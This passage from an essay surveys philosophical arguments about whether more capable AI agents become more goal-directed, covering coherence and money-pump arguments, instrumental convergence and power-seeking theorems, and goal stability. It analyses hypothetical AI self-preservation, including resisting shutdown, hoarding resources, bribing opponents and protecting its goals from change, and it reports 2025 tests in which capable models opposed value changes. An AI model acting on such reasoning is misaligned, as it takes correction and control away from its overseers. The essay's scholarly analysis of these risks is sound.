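Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the conclusion of the argument is empty because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take any agent, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action it could take now. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

A utility function can assign 1 to whatever an agent does at each step and less to anything else. Under that function, a robot that twitches on the floor forever is a perfect utility maximiser, though nobody would call it goal-directed.

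The academic's trades can be explained the same way. Perhaps she wanted to hold C for a minute, then B, then A, and thought the experience was worth $60. Grace compares her to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If he wanted to visit Paris, the airline hasn't exploited him. Whether an agent's preferences form a cycle depends on whether the A it starts with and the A it ends with are the same option. They are the same option if the agent's preferences are over contracts. But if its preferences are over whole histories of the world, the two are different options, and no sequence of trades can prove the agent inconsistent.

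Shah agreed that nobody would bother to build the twitching robot, and he thought people probably would build goal-directed AI. That is a prediction about what people will build, whereas his claim was that we cannot infer that an agent has goals from its intelligence alone.

Grace replies that coherence can make some behaviours likelier than others without ruling any out. She also argues that an agent can look coherent from outside while its preferences conflict, and that the conflict can still cause it to change. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the stop. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second car will probably move once the couple settle their argument.

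She applies this to an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for a membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for roughly what it could have had for $5. One could invent a utility function that gives a high value to exactly this sequence. But if the program actually wants its user to have both a membership and money, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change.

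Grace expects agents to end up as less conflicted versions of themselves as they become more coherent. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated passion. It will also waste less, much as a company gets more done under one chief executive than under three who take turns reversing each other's policies. She therefore expects coherence to make agents more goal-directed on average. She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and she notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not been enough to make humans coherent.

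In the discussion that followed, Grace and Shah found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Both accepted that an agent with weak or conflicting goals might be pushed towards stronger ones. Shah objected to an earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all, which Grace's argument doesn't supply. She acknowledges that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

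Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made a more basic objection in a comment on Grace's post. He argued that nobody knows what it means for a real agent, as opposed to a mathematical one, to maximise expected utility. If analysts infer preferences from behaviour, Shah's trick applies. Grace appeals to preferences inside the agent, but she identifies these by a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes, which is behaviour again. Ngo compared utility to a video game character's health points. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that a person has a number of health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that proving that doctors should sort patients by such a score would be a great advance in medicine. Ngo agreed that it might help with sorting patients, but he wouldn't want anyone to design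 an artificial liver by maximising its health points.

Ngo is right that Grace has no general definition of an inner preference, but an experimenter could find some conflicts without one by offering the gym program the $5 and $6 memberships side by side, many times and in different settings. If the program reliably picks the $5 one, it loses by its own standard whenever it ends up with the $6 one. This is the behaviourist sense of wanting, in which the twitching robot wants nothing. The test is much harder to run on an agent, such as a person, whose behaviour comes from a mix of habits, instincts and half-formed plans.

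### Preferences with gaps

An agent can violate the axioms by having too few preferences as well as too many. One example is the student who cannot rank law against music, even when one of them comes with a small scholarship. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

Giving two options the same utility doesn't correctly represent a gap in preferences between them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell give the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, which contradicts the person's preference for pepperoni.

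Gaps in an agent's preferences also seem to expose it to a money pump. The student prefers a place at law school with the scholarship (A) to the same place without it (A−), but she cannot rank a place to study music (B) against either.

1. She holds A, and someone offers her B in exchange. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept.
2. She now holds B, and someone offers her A−. She doesn't prefer B to A−, so she may accept again.

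If she accepts both times, she ends up at law school without the scholarship she started with. But her preferences did not require her to accept either time, whereas the academic with cyclic preferences preferred each thing she paid for.

Thornley proposes that an agent can remove the danger by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. The student turned down A when she accepted B, so she must refuse A−, which is worse than A, and keep B. She ends up studying music, which she doesn't consider worse than law with a scholarship, so she has lost nothing by her own standards. One reader of his post suggested that an exploiter could always swap her unranked options in whichever direction completed a money pump, because she would have no reason to object. Under Thornley's rule, however, she does have a reason to refuse the last swap.

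Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can work out in advance how it would respond to them. Suppose the rule did force an agent to take C when it preferred B. The rule must have excluded B because B was worse than some option A that the agent had turned down. Since C is worse than B and B is worse than A, C is also worse than A. The agent would therefore have given up A for a choice between two things it liked less, which an agent with foresight would never do.

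Thornley concludes that the first premise of the argument about AI is false. Some of the theorems its supporters cite, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, do not concern losses. The others constrain only an agent's beliefs or assume complete preferences. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they rest on assumptions that an agent need not satisfy. Completeness is especially important because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume it.

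### Is a refused option a sunk cost?

Gustafsson rejects this escape. He argues that when the student chooses between B and A−, A is no longer available. Her earlier refusal of A is a sunk cost, like the price of a theatre ticket she has already bought but no longer wants to use, and a rational agent considers only the options it still has. Taking A− at that point therefore can't be irrational.

But taking both swaps is clearly irrational if she knew what was coming. Gustafsson reasons that if a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational. The second choice isn't, so the first must be. He adds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent later does. It follows that the student was wrong to give up A for B even if she would then have kept B and was certain of it. Gustafsson uses this principle in his argument that rational preferences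 must be complete.

Surprisingly, although the student cannot rank music below law with a scholarship, she is not allowed to take the music place if she knows that someone will later offer her law without a scholarship. The objection to choosing music would disappear if that offer were not coming. Many people would rather give up the ban on considering refused options than accept this result.

Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, his argument doesn't show how capable AI systems will behave, as Thornley points out. An AI that followed Thornley's rule might commit what a philosopher would call the sunk-cost fallacy, but it wouldn't lose anything by doing so, and neither its makers nor its competitors would have any reason to punish it. The pressure towards coherence was supposed to come from losses. If the rule prevents them, the pressure to complete the AI's preferences has to come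 from something else, perhaps from the fact that an agent with complete preferences needs no such rule and may be simpler to build.

### A proof for agents with gaps

Sami Petersen turned the idea into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The student without a rule is unexploitable but not opportunistic, because she might lose the scholarship even though nothing forces her to.

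Petersen's rule builds on one from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). At each point the agent discards any plan still open to it that is worse than another open plan, along with any it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. From the plans that remain, it may pick any that wasn't worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule are opportunistic, including under uncertainty. The result holds for agents who simply re-plan at every step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. It holds without that restriction for agents who predict their own later choices and reason backwards from them.

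The theorems don't justify cyclic preferences. Bradley argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor full transitivity, but he keeps a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency. It forbids any cycle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. The academic's preferences among the three contracts still violate this condition.

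Another worry is that the rule might gradually fill the gaps in the student's preferences. After she turns down A, she treats B as if it were better than A−, and after enough choices she might behave exactly like someone with complete preferences. Petersen argues that this won't happen when agents know their options in advance, because every plan they might have picked at the outset was equally permissible. He compares such an agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still has no preference for hay.

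When the agent is offered options it hadn't thought of, its earlier refusals can determine its choice between options it cannot rank. Petersen proves that this effect is limited. Suppose the student can rank the places within law, within music and within medicine, but can never rank a place in one subject against a place in another. However many offers she receives, she can still choose freely among at least three options, one in each subject.

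A reader of his post was unconvinced because, as they understood it, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The reader argued that someone who hoped gaps in an AI's preferences would keep it from resisting shutdown wouldn't care that it could have picked a different plan. The agent's preferences do still contain gaps, as Petersen says, but the reader is right that an observer who saw it carry out only one long plan might never notice them.

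### Would AI avoid exploitation?

The second premise of the argument, that advanced AI will avoid such losses, has had less attention. The philosopher Adam Bales examines it in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which PhilPeople lists as published in 2025. He grants that developers will put great effort into making AI competent and that being easy to exploit is a form of incompetence. But he thinks the drawbacks of full protection against exploitation probably outweigh the benefits.

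Bales's first example is company boards. Companies compete ruthlessly, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Alice and Bob might prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards survive anyway, presumably because few people are in a position to exploit these cycles or because voting has other advantages.

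An AI would similarly lose money only if somebody knew about its conflicting preferences, wanted to exploit them and had something to trade. Coherent preferences would not protect it from most real exploitation, which relies on lies, threats or better information. A developer worried about an AI that trades shares might do better to teach it about finance than to check its preferences for cycles. It is also intractable for an agent that describes the world in enough detail to work out the expected utility of every option, or to behave as if it had. A real agent can only approximate this.

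Bales ends with the weaker prediction that pressure for competence will push AI systems towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, especially in situations that they often face and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This fits Grace's view that coherence is one pressure among several. It also suggests that a capable system is most likely to be inconsistent in unusual choices where mistakes do little harm.

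### Which of the four changes follows

These arguments support greater consistency but, on their own, not the other three changes. They support it only in the sense of removing cycles and similar conflicts between preferences, since an agent can leave gaps in its preferences without losing anything.

These arguments have no bearing on how many things an agent wants. A utility function can include one final goal or a hundred. If the academic gives up her preference for C over A, she still cares about both rank and pay, and has only decided how much of one she would trade for the other.

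The axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single moment, so they don't require it to keep the same goals over time. A person whose goals change every two years can satisfy all four axioms every day. She may waste some effort when her goals change, but whether a capable agent would try to prevent such changes in itself is a separate question.

Consistency is indirectly linked to the strength of goal-directedness. Grace is probably right that a consistent agent gets more done for the same effort, so it will look more determined. But it might also make less effort. If the man who buys cigarettes every evening and throws them away every morning resolved his conflict, he would stop doing both. The quarrelling couple, by contrast, would start their car and drive off if they resolved theirs.

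The case for consistency assumes that the agent's preferences are about outcomes, such as which contract it holds or how much money it has. If they are about its own actions or whole histories, the agent can be coherent and highly capable without trying to change the world much. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes a trading program that copies a profit-maximising trader whenever that trader would act legally, and otherwise makes no trades. The program has a valid utility function and would make nearly as much money as the trader. Chess programs are far better than any human player, yet they search only legal moves and never try to distract their opponents.

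The same post concedes that outcomes are often easier to train on than actions. A trading firm learns every day whether it made a profit, but it may wait years for a court to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers who reward what they can measure quickly may therefore end up with systems that care about outcomes. Money pumps would then put some pressure on those systems to become consistent, but their preference for outcomes would have come from training.

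## Formal arguments from useful intermediate goals

Money pumps can't show that more capable agents want more, because a perfectly consistent agent might want very little. Another argument is that a few things are useful for almost any purpose. A sculptor, a smuggler and a missionary can all use money, even though they may share no final goal. If intelligence helps an agent see what is useful to it, a more intelligent agent should have more instrumental goals, even if its final goals are the same.

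### Basic drives

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrates the idea with a robot whose only goal is to play chess, with no built-in drive to survive or acquire resources. It can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Faster algorithms would improve every later game, so it has a reason to rewrite its own software. More energy and matter would let it play more games, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting anyone to get them.

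In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and says that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which he thought would be difficult. For example, if designers made a robot feel nauseous whenever it considered changing its own code, the robot could build a second machine to run the improved code instead. But this workaround depends on the aversion covering only changes to the robot's own code. A robot that wanted its abilities to stay as they were would have no use for the second machine.

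Bostrom turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some instrumental goals make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, better thinking, better technology, more resources and keeping the agent's final goals unchanged. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, most people file tax returns, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so.

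### How foresight multiplies wants

Imagine a lighthouse keeper, Mirela, whose only final goal is that the lamp burns every night. If she can plan only for tonight, she wants oil. If she can plan a month ahead, she also wants a store of oil, because storms may keep the supply boat away. If she can plan a year ahead, she also wants spare parts, a boatman who likes her and her own good health. If she can plan thirty years ahead, she also wants an apprentice. Planning further ahead has taken her from one instrumental goal to six, without making her care about anything new for its own sake.

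Bostrom expects this pattern because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. If he is right, this supports the causal claim that intelligence itself changes what an agent wants, mainly by changing how many instrumental goals it has, while the number of final goals stays the same. The argument does not bear on consistency, because it assumes that the agent reliably takes the means to its ends.

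Ability can also remove instrumental goals. If Mirela learns to press lamp oil from olives that grow on her island, she no longer needs the boatman. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Foresight also adds little when the final goal is urgent and simple. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving itself first would only delay the milk.

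### Counting outcomes

A small example shows how one can predict an instrumental goal without knowing the final goal. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a utility for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, which effectively rules out ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest utility, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4 and staying on is best with probability 3/4.

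With n outcomes available by staying on, there are n + 1 in total, and the agent prefers to stay on unless shutdown happens to beat all the others:

P(staying on is best) = n/(n + 1)

The probability is 90% when n is 9 and 99% when n is 99.

Greater ability increases n. A program that can write software and run a business as well as sort mail can bring about more outcomes than one that can only sort mail, but shutdown still leads to only one. A single agent can also gain a reason to stay on as it becomes more capable, even if its final goal never changes. Suppose shutdown is the best of its four possible outcomes, and it then learns how to reach a fifth. There is a 1/5 chance that the new outcome is better than shutdown, in which case the agent would now prefer to stay on. Learning to reach more outcomes never gives an agent that already prefers to stay on a reason to shut down.

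Ability also matters because the agent has to be able to choose among the outcomes. If it stayed on but one of the three outcomes then occurred at random, staying on would be worth only their average. When the distribution of utilities is symmetric, that average is as likely to fall below the utility of shutdown as above it, so the probability that staying on is better drops from 3/4 to 1/2.

### The power-seeking theorem

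Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Co-author Rohin Shah argued that intelligence alone doesn't imply goals. The theorem is compatible with that view because it concerns an agent that already has a goal.

The agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. At every step it chooses an action that takes it to its next state, and rewards count for less the later they come, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the greatest possible total. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as follows:

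Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy earns starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s, and the average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change its current state. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent stays forever in the outcome it picks, the formula gives the average of the highest reward the agent can reach. In the small example, that average is 3/4 for staying on and 1/2 for shutdown.

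If two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the possibilities behind one include a copy, with the states relabelled, of the possibilities behind the other, then by the theorem at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the action with more possibilities as favour the other. For instance, if one outcome is shutdown and three involve staying on, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to them. The highest reward goes to shutdown in 6 of these and to an outcome of staying on in 18. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents who care almost as much about the distant future as about the present will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

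*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a longer work that includes the theorem, treats optimal policies as a reasonable formal model of highly intelligent agents. But the theorem varies the agent's goals while assuming that it always acts optimally. Applying the theorem to rising intelligence requires a further assumption that greater ability lets an agent reach more outcomes or brings its behaviour closer to optimal.

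Four assumptions carry the small example, and the theorem relies on similar ones:

- The agent's goals come from a lottery that favours no outcome over any other.
- The agent finds the best outcome and can reach it without cost or risk.
- The list of outcomes divides up the future in a way that matches what the agent cares about.
- The agent doesn't mind how it reaches an outcome, for example whether it disobeys an order on the way.

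### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that supporters of instrumental convergence fail to distinguish three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He accepts that money would help him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the law. An agent with several final goals can recognize that something would serve one of them and still not pursue it.

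Only the step from usefulness to pursuit matters for whether ability strengthens goals, since an agent can become more driven without endangering anyone. Thorstad's example shows that an agent's other goals can block that step, and he thinks understanding helps them do so. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, imagined a superintelligence that gives every human tumours to cure cancer quickly. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is good evidence that the model understood the objection, but a model's answers about what it would do are weak evidence of how it behaves on a long task.

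One of Thorstad's objections concerns how the theorem counts states. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Suppose Dreamland contains nine states and the agent could otherwise reach three. By the same reasoning as before, the best of the twelve has a 3/4 probability of being in Dreamland. If this prediction is sound, designers could make most agents harmless by giving them access to a large enough Dreamland. If it fails because any sensible agent would value all the dreams about equally, then counting states doesn't show that agents will avoid shutdown either.

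This is a serious problem for the claim that ability enlarges n. Only outcomes that the agent values differently matter, and a longer list may contain hardly any more of them. An agent that learns to file the same report in forty fonts may value all forty outcomes equally, in which case the extra fonts give it no more reason to avoid being shut down. Still, many new abilities do make possible outcomes that differ in ways an agent might care about, such as curing a disease or founding a town.

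Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's goals tells us anything about real agents. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would not make him more likely to harm her, although it would greatly increase the number of rearrangements that favour a crime. Developers likewise train AI systems towards particular goals rather than choosing goals at random. This leaves open whether training produces goals that favour power. Thorstad's earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), quotes a conjecture by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli that training would produce such goals for most ways of setting the rewards. He replies that this needs a separate argument.

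### An agent with random desires

Gallow accepts the lottery for the sake of argument and imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He assumes that no possible world is more likely than another to satisfy her, that she is as likely to value a world a given amount above the average as the same amount below it, and that knowing how much she values one world doesn't help us predict how much she values any other.

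In a single choice between two acts, with no choices to follow, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is gathering resources and the other is dancing the Macarena. This doesn't contradict the figure of 3/4 for staying on, which depends on the agent making a further choice later.

Gallow finds that Sia favours acts that leave less to chance and acts that lead to more choices, and that in many cases she will preserve her desires. In one of his examples, she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With four prizes, she waits unless today's prize is the best of the four, so she waits with probability 3/4.

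However, he points out that favouring later choices isn't the same as favouring survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette. If she picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, random desires make her much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

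This strange result comes from treating survival after one round and survival after two as unrelated worlds, equally likely to be her favourite. Real agents presumably value similar worlds similarly. When readers criticised his assumptions, Gallow answered that he had used the most natural distribution he could find, and asked which one they would use instead. The question is fair, because anyone who claims that "most" goals favour power needs some way of weighing goals against one another.

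Gallow also thinks people overlook the costs of pursuing intermediate goals. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money. Bostrom expects such costs to fall as technology improves. For example, an agent could launch a single self-copying space probe and in time collect resources from much of the observable universe. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls it low is assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right about an agent that hates to interrupt its calculations, but many costs consist of energy or materials that the agent could have used for something else, and skill does reduce those.

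### Power without counting

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. Like Turner and colleagues, he assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that we have no information favouring one outcome over another.

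If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to prefer it, because it can take whatever lottery it would have chosen before and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Such an agent will also make a small sacrifice or take a small risk to gain the extra power, so the result applies to how strongly agents pursue instrumental goals as well as how many they have.

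Tarsney applies this to survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, the one that follows from doing nothing, and a surviving agent can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. The surviving agent's options therefore include the destroyed agent's, however anyone counts the outcomes. Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. If an agent cares about obedience, refusing an order to shut down and then sitting idle doesn't bring about the same outcome as obeying.

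He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose an employer will post a clerk to one of four towns at random, but first lets her veto or favour one. Vetoing a town gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3, while favouring a town gives it a probability of 1/2 and each of the other three 1/6.

| The clerk's wants | Value of a veto | Value of favouring a town |
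|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: happy in any town but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: happy in only one town | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Neither choice gives her more power for every set of desires she might have, so knowing only that she is clever doesn't help an observer predict which she will choose.

Tarsney thinks the prediction is strongest for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents unless their prospects were already very good or getting it required very large sacrifices. In a world of many competing agents, none can hope for that much power, and seeking power closes off options such as a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence may then be of little use in predicting what agents will do. Greater intelligence would therefore strengthen the pursuit of power most in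 an agent that had surpassed its rivals.

### Agents that are easy to satisfy

The formula n/(n + 1) assumes that an agent always prefers one outcome to another, however slightly. Suppose instead that each outcome is either good enough or not, that the agent cares about nothing beyond this, and that each outcome independently has a chance q of being good enough. The agent then has a reason to resist shutdown only if shutdown isn't good enough and at least one of the n other outcomes is:

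P(reason to resist) = (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

| Outcomes available by staying on | No ties | Easy to please (q = 90%) | Hard to please (q = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 3 | 75% | 10% | 3% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 63% |

Extra ability makes almost no difference to the agent that is easy to satisfy, because shutdown already satisfies it nine times out of ten. The agent that is hard to satisfy changes far more, since it seldom finds a good enough outcome until it can reach many of them.

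A limit on how much value an agent can gain from resources can also restrain an agent that cares about several things. Thorstad's 2024 paper discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. They prove that the agent will strip a region it cares about if it can gain more elsewhere than it could lose there. Suppose a gardening robot values a village pond at 5 and could use the water on its roses. If more water always means more value, a skilful enough robot will find a use for the pond worth more than 5. If the water can never add more than 3 to the value of the roses, the robot will leave the pond alone however skilful it becomes. Thorstad suggests bounded utilities as one way for designers to reduce an agent's incentive to acquire resources.

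Bostrom warns that a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent gathers. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then keep checking that there are 32, gathering more resources for each check. The benefit of each check shrinks, but the agent has no reason to stop unless it values something else more.

This changes if checking uses even a small amount of resources. Suppose success is worth 1 and there is initially a 10% chance that something is wrong with the paperclips. Each check finds and corrects nine tenths of the remaining errors, so the first check is worth 0.09, the second 0.009 and the third 0.0009. If each check uses resources worth 0.001, the agent stops after two. If better technology cuts that to a hundredth, it stops after four. The agent is now far more capable, but it makes only two more checks and uses fewer resources on checking in total.

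However, the cost has to matter to the agent, so it must want something besides paperclips. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Limiting the agent's concern to one region of space would not have the same effect. Bostrom points out that an agent that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from the rest of the universe to build defences for it and computers to plan its upkeep.

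## Theory of self-change: would a smarter agent keep its goals?

In the arguments about useful intermediate goals, an agent's final goals are fixed. But a more intelligent agent might change its final goals, or become better at protecting them. This matters mainly for persistence, meaning whether a smarter agent drops its goals sooner.

### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, but he allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate people without a desire. Even if some beliefs can, an intelligent agent might never form them, or might have a stronger desire that overrides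 them.

The thesis also doesn't imply that an agent will keep its goals as it becomes more intelligent. A brilliant stamp collector and a dull one could both exist even if every collector who became brilliant stopped wanting stamps. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes an agent's final goal as moving through the space of possible goals. It might settle almost anywhere, always end at the same goal, or never settle.

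### Judging a new goal by the old one

The main argument for stability is that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. Bostrom concludes that the agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, although it will revise its instrumental goals whenever it learns something useful. He thinks this reason is even more fundamental than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself doesn't depend on any particular copy lasting.

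In Häggström's example, someone asks a superintelligent AI that wants only paperclips whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. The AI needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. It therefore asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is nearly always the goal it already has.

This assumes that the agent judges its whole future by its present goal. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day for ten days. After the first day, it can switch to wanting cakes, and it could make 50 cakes a day.

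| How the machine scores its options | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it switches | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made on the first day | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Paperclips made over all ten days | 100 | 10 | Keeps its goal |
| Each day's output of whatever it wants that day | 100 | 460 | Switches |

Under the second rule, greater ability gives the machine more reason to keep its goal. If it could make 1,000 paperclips a day, switching would mean making 9,000 fewer paperclips, instead of 90 fewer. Under the third rule, it would look for whichever goal was easiest to satisfy. Tests of language models in 2025 generally found that more capable models were more opposed to having their values changed.

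Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete part of its utility function, and so want fewer things, if that part used a lot of memory and would rarely affect a decision. People often let their final goals drift, and he suggests this may be because they don't know exactly what those goals are.

### The timing problem

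*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, does not require an agent to keep its goals. The argument does not cover ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Ronya, for example, has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She never turns down cake while she has the goal, so she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time.

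One reader replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that unless she presses a button, she will lose the goal overnight and the wall will never be blue. The reader argued that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and can't get one without pressing the button.

Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to make sure she lacked something she would need the next day, such as her brushes. But they make an exception for the goal itself, because someone who has abandoned a goal can't fail by her own standards when she doesn't achieve it. The reader answered that people are irrational when they fail to take the necessary means to a goal, not when they fail to achieve it, and that keeping the goal is one of those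 means.

The reader has the better argument if Marian wants a blue wall, because losing her brushes and losing her goal would both leave the wall unpainted. The exception makes sense only if she instead wants to avoid failing at whatever goals she has at the time. Another reader, Seth Herd, made a similar point when he suggested that the paper separates having a goal from desiring anything.

In the same discussion, Southan accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and said that the paper doesn't predict what AI systems will do. He also found it plausible that developers will build AI systems that judge the future by their present goals, as people tend to. But he argued that this would follow from how the systems were built, not from instrumental rationality alone. The table supports this point, since an agent following any of the three rules could be very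 skilled at making things, but only the second rule always favours keeping the goal.

### Would a general intelligence reflect on its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence from general intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find means to a given goal, while general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. In their example, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but doubt that it holds for general intelligence.

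Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary superintelligent program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They consider four possible explanations: the program can't reflect on its goals, it can but doesn't, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but doesn't act on the new ones. They find all four unconvincing because people reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

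Häggström agrees with them about two of the four. A superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since it can do any thinking that humans can. It would also act on any new goals, because an AI's goals are by definition what it acts to achieve. He thinks it would sometimes reflect on its final goals, though nobody knows how often. But he expects it to revise them only in special circumstances, because it would judge any new goal by its current one.

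He also answers the question about Go. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program uses "better" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", then it is also false that keeping a promise is better when the number of wins is the same. The program can fully understand the moral claim and still reject it. Häggström suggests that people revise their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want, not because they are more intelligent than such a machine.

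The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip AI couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that an AI that changed its mind this way never had the goal of maximising paperclips, and that its real goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This comes close to making goals permanent by definition, and Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. Under either description, the machine's behaviour would look the same, since it would make paperclips for years and then start protecting forests.

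Häggström's argument works well for an agent that has one precise goal and knows what it is. Müller and Cannon's applies better to agents like us, who have many vague goals and often have to decide which matters most. But even the general in their example withdraws from the battle because she still has the larger goal of winning the war.

### Does superintelligence bring moral insight?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that even making paperclips is too vague a goal for programmers to specify in full. They would have to decide whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. A superintelligence would therefore have to learn its final goal. That seems impossible if any standard it used to correct its goal would turn out to be its real goal. Petersen replies that it could aim for coherence among its beliefs and possible goals, which he considers too formal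 a standard to be a goal itself. For example, it would have to revise a goal that both required and prohibited clips shorter than 20 nanometres.

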